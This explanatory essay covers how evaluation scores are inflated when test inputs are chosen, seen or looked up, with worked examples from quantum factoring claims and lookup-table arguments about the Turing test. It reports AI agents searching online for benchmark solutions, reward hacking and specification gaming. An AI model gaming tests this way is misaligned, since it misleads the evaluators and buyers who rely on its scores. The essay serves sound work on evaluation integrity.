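# Gaming evaluations by choosing, seeing or looking up the test inputs

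## How knowing the questions can stand in for ability

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of questions or tasks, grading the responses and reporting the share that were right. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of these questions or tasks. Each question or task is a test input, and the answer key is the stored list of correct answers or reference solutions used for grading. The verifier is whoever runs the test and has to rely on its result. The evaluated party is whoever gains from a high score, which can be the developer that built the system, the system itself (training often rewards it for scoring well), or both.

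A test score is useful mainly as evidence about inputs outside the test. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, wants to know how it will do on next year's patients, none of whom are in the test, and has to infer this from the sample of cases that are. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set. The distinction matters even when everyone is honest. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the estimate of generalized accuracy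 also has to account for which questions happened to end up in the benchmark.

A larger sample shrinks that kind of uncertainty but does not correct for stored answers. A program that consists only of a table of 500 test questions and their answers would score 100% on the benchmark and have no response to any other question. The usual error calculation would not reveal this. The standard error of a simple average is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number, and 500 right answers have a standard deviation of zero, so the margin of error would also be zero. A test score supports conclusions about performance outside the test only if the system reaches its answers on the test in the way it would reach them elsewhere.

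Lookup is producing an answer by retrieving it, from memory or from an outside source, instead of working it out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. The scores alone don't show which student reasoned. Under the paper's definition, prior access spoils a score only when it lets the system earn that score without using the claimed ability. Finding the answer key would therefore spoil the score of a model sold for its medical reasoning, but lookup is legitimate when the test is of an assistant sold for its skill at finding documents and the assistant has to find them.

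### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, describes the general problem. It uses the term for behaviour that meets the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. On a test, this means meeting the scoring rule without doing what the verifier wrote the rule to measure. In one example, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead. In another, a program steering a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. The researchers had collected about 60 such cases and traced them to several causes, including badly chosen intermediate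 rewards, bugs in simulators, and human judges whom a system could fool. In a case of the last kind, a robot hand appeared to hold an object because it hovered between the object and the camera.

A student who copies another student's answers to earn a reward for good homework is gaming a specification, and a system that looks up a benchmark's answers does the same. The benchmark's literal rule is to give correct answers to particular inputs, but the verifier's purpose is to find out whether the system can answer inputs of that kind. Lookup satisfies the rule without showing whether the system has that ability.

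The larger class has kept growing since 2020, mostly under the name of reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers cases from the circling boat to recent models that retrieve known solutions to the coding problems in their tests. It also includes a medical classifier that learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. For evaluations, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, separates "solution contamination", in which a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring program. The two need different remedies, because even perfectly hiding the answers doesn't stop a scoring program from accepting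 wrong ones.

### Choosing the inputs, seeing them, reaching the answers

An evaluated party can exploit test inputs through three kinds of access.

An evaluated party that chooses the test questions can score well without any stored answers. Suppose a developer's system can solve half of the problems in a large pool. The developer runs it on 200 of them, keeps the roughly 100 that it solved, and offers those to the verifier as a test. If the system answers the same way the second time, it scores 100%. Searching the training data for leaked questions would find nothing wrong, because the system works out every answer itself. The remedy is a verifier-controlled input, which the verifier draws and the evaluated party can neither predict nor influence.

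A system may have already seen the test inputs, answers or close copies of them in its training data, which is called contamination. The standard precaution is a held-out set: test inputs that the verifier keeps from the evaluated party until the test, and preferably afterwards as well. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme planned to start in summer 2026, takes this approach by testing volunteers' models on blind data inside a sequestered environment. NIST cautions against expecting results on the few datasets and tasks AITE has so far to carry over to new ones. The same caution applies to held-out sets generally, because keeping the inputs secret stops a system from scoring well through recall but doesn't widen the range of inputs tested.

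Angulo and colleagues use the word contamination more widely, to include problems that secrecy does not prevent, and sort its forms by the precaution that fails to stop each one. A held-out set keeps the test questions from leaking. It does not help if the verifier wrote the questions from published case reports that the model was trained on, or if the test asks for a prediction about an event that had already happened when training ended. It also fails if the questions are new but follow a familiar template, because the model can then apply the pattern without the reasoning the verifier wanted to test. Models with high scores on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

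The evaluated party may also find the answers during the test. This has become a practical concern with agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. Hamin and Edelman searched their centre's past evaluation logs and found models looking up walkthroughs for hacking exercises online and fetching newer versions of the code they had to repair. Even a new question that is in no training data can be looked up once its answer is online. Whether lookup happens depends on what a particular system does in a particular run, so, as Angulo and colleagues point out, a benchmark's author cannot certify in advance that the benchmark is free of it.

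How much models gain from finding solutions varies widely between tests, so a verifier cannot assume that a low figure from one test applies to another. In Hamin and Edelman's logs, at least 0.3% of runs on one benchmark and at least 0.1% on another succeeded because the model reached the solution, which would barely change a score. But NIST reports that Scale AI caught models searching for the benchmark questions they were answering, and that performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked the website that hosted many of those benchmarks. Rogero cites a 2026 audit of one model's coding runs in which more than half of the successes came from retrieving a known solution.

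### Developers, systems and accidents

The same inflated score can come from a developer that wanted it, a system that found a shortcut, or an accident. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), test items get into training data either because developers put them there deliberately or because developers collect web text indiscriminately and the items come with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for out-of-scope or forbidden shortcuts in its tests of hacking ability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI, reports that every model examined for this behaviour attempted some, and that searching the internet for solutions was among the common ones. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating entered the institute's published results.

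Motive doesn't affect whether the score is valid, though it does matter for what the verifier should do next. AISI calls the behaviour cheating without necessarily implying deceptive intent. NIST likewise considers whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

Rules and penalties can deter a developer, which has a reputation and signs contracts. But a developer also has the most means to game a test, since it controls the training data and often the choice of test. The stronger safeguard is to take control of the inputs away from the developer and, where it might swap or retrain the model afterwards, to demand a commitment, a cryptographic record that fixes the model at one moment without revealing it. An AI system signs no contracts, and although verifiers do instruct systems not to look up answers, Angulo and colleagues refuse to count such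 instructions as a safeguard, arguing that a certificate of integrity cannot rest on the compliance of the system under test. Isolating the system from the answers and reviewing what it did are effective. Deterrence cannot prevent accidents, because a developer can promise in good faith not to train on a benchmark and still collect a copy from a web forum. The remedy is to search the training data for copies and to keep questions off the public web.

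The categories overlap when a model learns to exploit loopholes during training. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If a practice task has a loophole, training can teach the model to use loopholes, and NIST warns that models may have had the chance to learn this before an evaluation. The model then does the gaming, but it picked up the habit from the developer's training, though the developer may never have wanted it.

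### How much the score rises

A simple model shows what access does to a number. Take a test of N items. The system recalls the answers to a share c of them, and gets all of those right, which gives cN correct answers. Of the remaining (1 − c)N items it solves a share a by its own ability, which gives another (1 − c)aN. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the score:

s = c + (1 − c)a

If c = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the system recalls 30 items on a 100-item test and solves 35 of the other 70. It therefore scores 0.65, although its ability is 0.5. The natural reading of c is the share of items the system recalls, but the formula works equally well for items whose answers an agent fetched during the test and for items that a developer selected because the system had already solved them.

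A system's score exceeds its ability by s − a = c(1 − a), so for a given c the weakest systems gain most. At c = 0.3, a system with an ability of 0.9 gains 3 points and one with an ability of 0.2 gains 24. If two systems have the same exposure, the difference between their scores is the difference in their abilities multiplied by 1 − c. If their exposure differs, the ranking can reverse. A system with an ability of 0.6 and no leaked items scores 0.60, which is lower than the score of the weaker system in the earlier example.

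If the verifier knew c, it could calculate the ability as a = (s − c)/(1 − c). Usually it does not know c, so it cannot work out the ability from the score alone. A score of 0.65 is consistent with an ability of 0.65 and no items recalled, an ability of 0.3 and half the items recalled, or an ability of 0 and 65% of the items recalled.

The formula depends on two assumptions, either of which may be false: that the system always answers recalled items correctly, and that those items are no harder than the rest (nor easier, if a is to stand for ability on the whole test). On the first, according to *Excess Separability* (2026), Magar and Schwartz showed that a model can memorise a test item without this changing its answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, found that models did worse on memorised multiple-choice questions than on others. This is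 weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions compared may also have differed in difficulty. On the second assumption, *The Benchmark Ceiling* holds that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and distribute them less widely.

Adding two variables relaxes both assumptions. Let r be the share of leaked items that the system answers correctly, and b the share of those items that it would have solved without the leak. The inflation is then c(r − b), which reduces to the simple formula when r = 1 and b = a.

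Measuring b takes a second copy of the model that never saw the leaked items, which is almost never available. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, built such pairs. They trained two models identically, except that one also received test items at random, each repeated between 1 and 256 times. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the larger pairs to simulate tests of 500 items with c = 0.3, and compared the contaminated score with the score of the clean twin. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, the typical error of the uncorrected score was:

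| Leaked items | Copies of each in training | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 |
| Easy ones | 64 or 256 | 0.5 |
| Hard ones | 64 or 256 | 29.2 |

With 30% of the items leaked, the score could rise by at most 30 points. Leaking hard items raised it by nearly that much, because the clean model would have failed nearly all of them (b near 0) and the contaminated one got nearly all of them right (r near 1). Leaking easy items added almost nothing, since the model would have solved them anyway. When the leaked items appeared only once in training, r was barely higher than b. The error also varied by benchmark: under the same heavy repetition of random items, it ranged from 3.9 points on one version of a common-sense test to 24.0 on a test of factual recall.

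So the share of leaked items is a poor guide to the damage unless the verifier also knows which items leaked and how often the system was exposed to them. If accidental leaks fall mainly on easy items, the simple formula will tend to overstate their effect. A developer trying to raise its score has strong reason to leak hard items, and the formula understates the effect of those leaks. The simulation covers only exact copies, in models with eight billion parameters and far less training text than commercial ones, so its figures are more useful for showing the pattern than for correcting published scores.

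A verifier who wants to keep c small, or at least to know its size, first finds out who chose the inputs and who has seen them. The verifier then draws inputs that the evaluated party cannot predict, audits any data that party supplied, and builds a held-out set and keeps it secret. Once testing begins, the verifier limits what repeated submissions reveal, checks whether a score comes from memory, stops agents from looking up answers, and tests programs against checks that the agent cannot read, before finally judging the published score.

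## Finding out who chose the inputs and who has seen them

Before running a test or relying on someone else's, a verifier can write an access record that lists five facts about each test input: who selected it, who knew the answer, when the developer stopped changing the system, what preprocessing the rules allowed, and who ran the test. These facts determine which conclusions the score can support, and the verifier can collect most of them without access to the system.

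| Entry | Answer that supports a claim of ability | What the score leaves open otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the input | Someone with no stake in the score, by a random draw | The evaluated party picked inputs it could already solve |
| Who knew the answer | Nobody, or only the verifier | The evaluated party stored the answer or built the system around it |
| When the developer fixed the system | Before the developer could see the input | The developer adjusted the system to suit the input |
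| What preprocessing the rules allowed | None, or steps that the verifier has listed and can repeat | A person or another program did the hard part |
| Who ran the test | The verifier, or someone who reports every run | The evaluated party repeated the test and reported its best run |

A bad entry identifies an explanation of the score that the test cannot rule out. It does not prove that anyone cheated, but the verifier should narrow the conclusion to what the test still supports. Suppose a developer chose the inputs but did not have the answers, froze the system beforehand and let the verifier run the test. The result shows that the system can solve those inputs, which is enough for a buyer who needs only those solved, but it is poor evidence about any others. If the developer also had the answers, the result may not even show that the system can solve the chosen inputs. If nobody can fill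 in an entry, the verifier should assume the unfavourable answer.

A record for each input is useful because test sets are often mixed. If the developer supplied 100 of 500 questions and the verifier drew the rest, the verifier can still use the score on the other 400.

### Factoring records on quantum computers

Claims to have factored large numbers with quantum computers make a good worked example because each input is a single number and anyone can check an answer by multiplying, so nobody disputes the grading. Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, as 3 and 5 give 15. The RSA encryption system depends on nobody being able to do this for the product of two very large primes. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large and reliable enough quantum computer do it.

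Researchers have since run small versions of the algorithm on real machines, and press reports have tended to rank the results by the largest number factored. The experimenters are the evaluated party, and they normally also run the test. The verifier is any reader who wants to know how close these machines are to breaking RSA.

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor N, one picks a random number a, called the base, and takes the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by N. The remainders eventually repeat, and the length of the cycle is the period, r. For N = 15 and a = 7 they are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r = 4. Since aʳ leaves a remainder of 1, aʳ − 1 is a multiple of N, and when r is even it splits into two parts:

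aʳ − 1 = (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1)

In the example, the parts are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the factors of 15 are 3 and 5. If r is odd, or the split yields nothing useful, one starts again with another base. For a large N, an ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding r, so the quantum computer does that step.

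### Building the answer into the circuit

Some bases have very short periods. For N = 15, base 11 has a period of 2, because 11² = 121 is one more than 8 × 15. A short period makes the quantum part of the work much smaller. Experimenters called simplifying the circuit in this way "compiling" the algorithm.

*Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (Smolin, Smith and Vargo, 2013) showed that every product of two different odd primes has a useful base with period 2. This base is one more than a multiple of one prime and one less than a multiple of the other. (For 15, 11 is one more than 2 × 5 and one less than 4 × 3.) Its square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either prime, and so also when divided by their product, N. But to construct the base this way, the experimenter must already know the two primes, which the experiment is supposed to find.

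With a period of 2, the quantum part needs only two qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and one gate linking them, however large N is. The best uncompiled circuit that Smolin and colleagues knew of would have needed 1,154 qubits for RSA-768, a 768-bit number, and 30,002 for a 20,000-bit number.

They planned to run the two-qubit circuit but began by tossing coins. The one qubit that the experimenter measures comes out as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a fair coin gives the same results. They tossed a penny 20 times to "factor" RSA-768, and a quarter 20 times for a 20,000-bit number, which has about 6,000 decimal digits. In *Factoring the largest number ever with a quantum computer*, the quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney (2020) reported running the two-qubit circuit on a real machine for a 6,021-digit number. In the post, dated April Fools' Day, he calls the base a "magic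 number" and trails off when explaining how he found it.

The access record of such an experiment would show that the experimenters knew the answer and used it to design the circuit. The result can support a claim about controlling two qubits, but not one about factoring. Smolin and colleagues recommend judging a factoring experiment by the length of the period it finds, not the size of the number it factors. They also said that every factoring experiment up to then had benefited from the same shortcut to varying degrees. According to a blog post from the time, *Simple circuit "factors" arbitrarily large numbers*, they became curious because the demonstrations had been using fewer qubits while the number factored went up from 15 to 21.

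People who agree about all of this still disagree about the record for Shor's algorithm. Bagourd, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues (2025) credit a 2016 experiment with factoring 15 without prior knowledge of the factors, in *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms*. The computer scientist Stephan Neuhaus counts a 2012 experiment on 21 as the standing record in the abstract of his OpenSSL Conference talk, *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records on an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025). Gidney (2025) does not count it in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* As far as he knows, every experiment on 21 has avoided the hard multiplications by using information equivalent to the factors. The record is therefore 15 or 21, depending on how much preprocessing one allows.

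Experimenters can at least disclose what they did. *Demonstration of a Logical Architecture Uniting Motion and In-Place Entanglement* (2025) labels its Shor circuit "pre-compiled" in the section heading and explains that such circuits rely on knowledge effectively equivalent to the answer. A reader can fill in most of the access record from these disclosures.

### Ten RSA-2048 numbers

An experimenter who chooses the number doesn't need a compiled circuit, because some very large numbers are easy to factor by ordinary arithmetic. Wang, Yu and Pei (2025), in *A First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 Integer by D-Wave Quantum Computer*, reported factoring ten numbers of 2,048 bits, the size of many RSA keys in use. They first converted factoring into an optimisation problem, the kind that D-Wave's machines handle. They acknowledge in the abstract that the numbers are "special integers"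 but still conclude that the method is effective for attacking RSA.

PostQuantum's *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?* explains that the numbers were special because the two factors of each differed only in two low binary digits, worth 2 and 4. *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) found that the factors were 2 or 6 apart in all ten cases.

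The weakness is easy to see in a small number such as 10403. Adding 1 gives 10404, which is 102 squared. So 10403 = 102² − 1² = (102 − 1)(102 + 1), and the factors are 101 and 103. In general, if the factors are x − d and x + d, then

N = x² − d², so N + d² = x²

For the ten RSA-2048 numbers, d is either 1 or 3. To find out which, Gutmann and Neuhaus add 9 to the number and take the whole-number square root. If the root is exact, d is 3. For example, 10807 + 9 = 104², so the factors of 10807 are 104 − 3 = 101 and 104 + 3 = 107. If 8 is left over, d is 1, as with 10403, since 10403 + 9 = 102² + 8.

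Gutmann and Neuhaus implemented this on the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981 whose processor has no instruction for multiplying or dividing. The program takes up 538 bytes, not counting the number itself, and it factored all ten numbers correctly. They ran it on an emulator that counts processor cycles, and the counts work out at about 16.5 seconds per number on the original machine. Their paper is partly a joke, and it also uses a dog that barks three times to factor 15 and 21, which are both divisible by three. But anyone judging a score without a full access record can use the same method, which is to check whether a trivial program gets the same score on the same inputs. If it does, the score is no evidence of the ability in question.

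Numbers like the RSA-2048 ones had been used before. Aaronson describes in *Quantum computing motte-and-baileys* how the company Zapata Computing claimed a record in 2019 for factoring 1,099,551,473,989, which is 1,048,589 × 1,048,601. Those factors are only 12 apart, which makes them easy to find, because adding 36 to the number gives the square of 1,048,595. An ordinary computer had also done much of the work by reducing the problem to a three-qubit circuit. Gutmann and Neuhaus compare such numbers to a stage magician's deck in which every card is the same. Real RSA keys don't have this weakness, because the software that generates them keeps the two primes far apart.

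### Criteria for a convincing result

Gutmann and Neuhaus propose rules for future claims of quantum factoring, and each one takes away a particular kind of access.

| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| An uninvolved third party multiplies two random primes of 64 or 128 bits each, far apart and with an even mix of zeros and ones | Choosing a number that is easy to factor |
| The third party discards the factors and hands over only the product | Designing the experiment around a known answer |
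| No computer converts the number into a different problem first | Doing the hard part before the quantum computer starts |
| The experiment recovers the factors of ten different numbers | Passing off one lucky or hand-picked success as an ability |

The primes must also be large, because a simple search would find small ones. Discarding the factors is possible only because multiplication can confirm a correct answer. Most AI benchmarks need an answer key, so somebody has to hold it and the verifier has to keep it from the developer.

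The second requirement is the weak point. Gutmann and Neuhaus say that a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, can factor products of this size without much effort, so an experimenter could recover the discarded factors on a laptop and build a compiled circuit from them. The ban on preprocessing forbids this, but enforcing it depends on supervision, and the proposal doesn't say who runs the test.

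A much larger random number would make supervision unnecessary, since no ordinary computer could factor it. The number would have to be very large, because *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using its model Claude and idle graphics processors. Such methods still cannot factor RSA-2048. If an outsider had drawn the ten numbers at random, the D-Wave result would have been extraordinary.

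The ban must also state exactly what it covers, because Shor's algorithm includes steps on an ordinary computer. Smolin and colleagues don't object to software that helps design the circuit, provided it doesn't use the answer. Bagourd and colleagues, who ran the algorithm on an IBM machine, had to generate a separate circuit for every combination of number and base. That is legitimate, but it means they didn't fix the whole system before seeing the input. They recommend that a thorough benchmark use circuits that take any number up to a given size as input.

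The rules also don't require experimenters to report failures. A team could ask for 200 numbers and publish only the ten it factored. Ten successes with random numbers of this size would still prove that the machine can factor, but readers would overestimate its reliability.

### Demonstrations, records and measures of progress

Gutmann and Neuhaus concede in a footnote that the papers behind the 2001, 2012 and 2019 experiments on 15, 21 and 35 never claimed to set records. The papers presented the experiments as demonstrations of Shor's algorithm, and the media later called them records. According to PostQuantum's *Why "They've Only Factored 15" Is the Wrong Way*, the 2001 team claimed precise control of a small quantum system and noted that this did not imply the method would scale. This is a good defence, because a team's claim that it controlled seven atomic nuclei well enough to run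 a certain circuit still holds if it already knew the factors of 15. But it doesn't help Wang and colleagues, who drew a conclusion about attacking RSA.

Critics of factoring as a benchmark also make an argument that counts against the proposed rules, which is that factoring is too hard a test to show progress. Gidney compared the circuits for factoring 15 and 21 by counting the gates that link qubits, which account for most of the resources a circuit needs. The circuit for 15 has 21 of these gates, and the circuit for 21 has 2,405, about 115 times as many. Factoring 15 takes exceptionally few because most of the multiplications are by 1, and the rest reduce to little more than swapping digits. Larger numbers will need error correction, which combines many unreliable qubits into a more reliable one, and Gidney and PostQuantum would both rather track progress in that. With 64-bit factors,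 every machine today would score zero, and machines could improve a great deal without scoring any higher.

The objection is right about measuring progress, but the rules are still useful for checking a claim to have factored a number. Just accepting smaller problems doesn't work either, because they are easy to solve by luck. In April 2026 Project Eleven, which campaigns for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, awarded a prize of one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit key with a variant of Shor's algorithm. The key was an elliptic-curve key, the type Bitcoin uses, so breaking it did not involve factoring. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* describes how the researcher Yuval Adam then replaced the winner's quantum computer with a laptop's random number generator and still recovered the key.

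A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values, few enough for random guesses to hit the right one. Gidney (2026), in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, had warned the organisers about this. He found nothing wrong with the winner's circuit, and three independent physicists had judged the entries, but nobody had checked whether the method still worked without the quantum computer. The organisers have since accepted the criticism.

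Bagourd and colleagues built that comparison into their experiments. They worked out where the correct outcomes should fall, then compared the share that landed there with the share expected from random outcomes. For 15, 36.2% landed there, against 25.8% expected at random. For 21, the figures were 24.1% and 16.7%. This gives a graded measure of performance on small numbers without implying that the machine has factored a large one.

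Their results for 35 show that the access record should also cover the choice of base. With base 4, 18.3% of outcomes fell in the right places, against 17.0% by chance, and the result failed their test of statistical significance. With base 8, which has a shorter period, the figures were 27.9% and 25.4%, and the result passed. An experimenter who tried both bases and published only the base 8 result would have reported a success. Bagourd and colleagues ask researchers to disclose how they chose the base and, ideally, to include the worst case.

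The 2026 experiments have not moved to larger numbers. *From Period Finding to Lattice Sampling* (2026) compares Shor's algorithm with a newer one, by Oded Regev, on real hardware, but only for 15. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor*, also factored 15, but they ran all six usable bases, so they could not have picked a favourable one. The results matched the theoretical distribution almost perfectly each time. However, they left out one of the three rounds of measurement because its outcome is certain, since the fourth power of every usable base leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. Knowing this already narrows the period to 2 or 4.

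## Choosing inputs the evaluated party cannot predict

The proposed rules for quantum factoring have an outsider draw the numbers at random, and the same precaution works for tests of many other abilities. Suppose a system has no ability at all and relies on a table of stored answers, which covers m of the N inputs that the verifier might draw. Each random draw has a probability of m/N of landing on an input in the table. If the draws are independent, the probability that the table holds the answers to all k of them is

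(m/N)^k

A table with 90% coverage will probably answer one question correctly, but its chance of answering 50 correctly is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the developer had chosen the 50 questions, or seen them in advance, a table with 50 entries would have been enough to answer them all.

The formula gives the chance of a perfect run. The same table would still average 45 right answers out of 50, because lookup earns points even when the inputs are drawn at random. Random draws make the score an unbiased estimate of the share of inputs that the system gets right, by whatever means. A buyer may want to know only that share, but a verifier who wants to rule out a table has to require a near-perfect score on enough draws, and the number of draws needed rises quickly with coverage. Against a table that covers 99% of the inputs, it takes 299 draws to push the chance of a perfect run below 5%. Guessing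 also raises the chance of a perfect run. If the questions are yes-or-no and the system guesses at random whenever the table has no entry, 90% coverage gives a 95% chance of getting each question right and a 7.7% chance of getting all 50 right.

### The Turing test and the table that holds everything

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a lookup table could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's typed conversation from a person's. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares the test to interactive proofs in computer science, in which a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by responding to messages that the verifier generates partly at random.

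One such proof concerns two large networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that they differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The networks are too big for the verifier to check this directly, so the verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy matches both equally well and the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2^k, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. The coin tosses have to stay secret because a prover who could predict them would answer correctly every time, even if the networks had the same structure.

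Shieber applies similar reasoning to abilities. In this argument, a system has a general capacity if it responds correctly to more than half of all possible inputs. The verifier draws k inputs at random and passes the system if it gets more than three quarters of them right. A system without the capacity then passes with a probability below exp(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test, not a theorem about it, and a human judge doesn't pick remarks uniformly from everything that anyone could type.

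Random draws cannot expose a table that covers every input. The philosopher Ned Block described one in 1981 (Shannon and McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956). His machine stores a sensible reply to anything a judge could type at any point in a conversation of up to an hour, with the replies modelled on those of a fictional Aunt Bertha. Here m/N is 1, so the machine passes every time, yet Block thought it obviously unintelligent. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that anyone who relies on Block's example must stick to the exhaustive table rather than a vaguely imagined set of tricks. The problem with an exhaustive table is its size, which can be calculated.

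Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation such a table could cover. He assumed 200 spoken words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, which comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or roughly 100,000. If the table needs at least one bit for each conversation, a store of S bits lasts for

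t = log₂(S) / 16.7 seconds

| Storage available | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit far smaller than an atom) | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough for a stored reply to arrive in time at the speed of light | 27 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | under 6 seconds |

Making the universe ten times older adds only 0.6 seconds to the first figure. In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber concludes that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most, which he considers too short to count as a Turing test.

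The calculation is a strong answer to Block's machine, but it doesn't show that whatever passes a long Turing test is intelligent, and Shieber doesn't claim that it does. It also doesn't rule out a program that stores general patterns and fills in the details, which needs far less space. To guard against that kind of program, a verifier has to vary the patterns as well as the details.

### Small and guessable input spaces

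Conversation has an unusually large number of possible inputs, but many tests draw from far fewer. There are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, so a table of all their sums would fit easily on a phone. For 20-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10^39 pairs, and no table could hold more than a tiny fraction of them. A system could pass the three-digit test by looking up the answers, so only a good score on the 20-digit test is evidence that it can add.

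N is the number of inputs that the verifier's procedure might produce, which can be much smaller than the number of conceivable inputs. If the verifier draws 50 questions at random from a public bank of 2,000, the developer can store all 2,000. A program that generates fresh questions has the same weakness if it starts from a number the developer can guess. If the verifier uses the date of the test as that number, there are only 365 possible tests a year, and anyone with a copy of the program can generate them all in advance.

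Some inputs may also be more likely than others, in which case the total probability of the inputs in the table replaces m/N. The thousand most common questions to a customer helpline are a tiny fraction of the questions people could ask, but they might make up 90% of the calls. A table of answers to those thousand questions would then do as well on a random sample of calls as the 90% table did at the start.

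### Fixing the system before drawing the inputs

Even a vast input space gives no protection if the developer can adjust the system after seeing the draw. The safe order is:

1. The developer fixes the system.
2. The verifier draws the inputs.
3. The system responds.

A verifier could draw the inputs first and keep them secret, but the test would then depend on nobody leaking them. Inputs drawn after the developer has fixed the system cannot leak in time to influence it.

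If the developer will hand over a copy of the system, the verifier can keep that copy and test it. Commercial developers often refuse because the model is their main asset. They can instead give the verifier a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The developer adds a long random number to the model file and runs both through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The developer then sends the verifier only the string.

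A good commitment is hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the model, and binding, meaning that the developer has no practical way to find a different model that produces the same string. The random number is needed for hiding, because without it anyone who suspected which file was used could hash that file and compare the result with the string. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the file and the random number, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

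A developer that commits only to a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can still change the standing instructions, search tools or filters around the model, and any of these changes could alter the answers. The verifier should therefore have the developer commit to everything that affects a response.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A developer who wants to keep its model private will never open the envelope, but it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The proof that the two networks differ is already zero-knowledge if the verifier follows the rules. The verifier gets back only the result of the coin toss, which it already knew, so it learns only that the networks differ.

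For a model, the statement might be "the model in this commitment answers at least 95% of these inputs correctly", and the weights are the private evidence for it. With a sound proof system, a prover who has valid evidence can convince the verifier, and anyone without it is extremely unlikely to succeed.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a general tool for this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof short enough to check quickly. The tool translates a model's calculation into a long list of arithmetic constraints and proves that the private weights satisfy them all. At the time, proving a single output of an image classifier with about 20,000 weights took 3.1 seconds. For a language model with 250,000 weights, tiny even then, it took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file, though checking the proof took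 under three seconds. South and colleagues accepted that the time and storage required ruled out the largest models.

When such a proof covers a fixed dataset, it shows that the committed model produces the stated outputs, and hence the stated score, on that dataset. Users can also challenge the developer to prove that a later response came from the same model. South and colleagues had in mind an AI version of the Volkswagen scandal, in which a vendor reports safety results for one model and then serves customers another. A proof made after the fact is slightly weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that the developer's committed model can give the response, not that it did so at the time.

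None of this concerns inputs outside the dataset. South and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a developer could overfit a model to the benchmark, serve that same model faithfully and pass every check. For a public benchmark, the proof shows that the score was calculated correctly, but the score is still just as weak as evidence of the model's ability.

### A certified model that fails on fresh data

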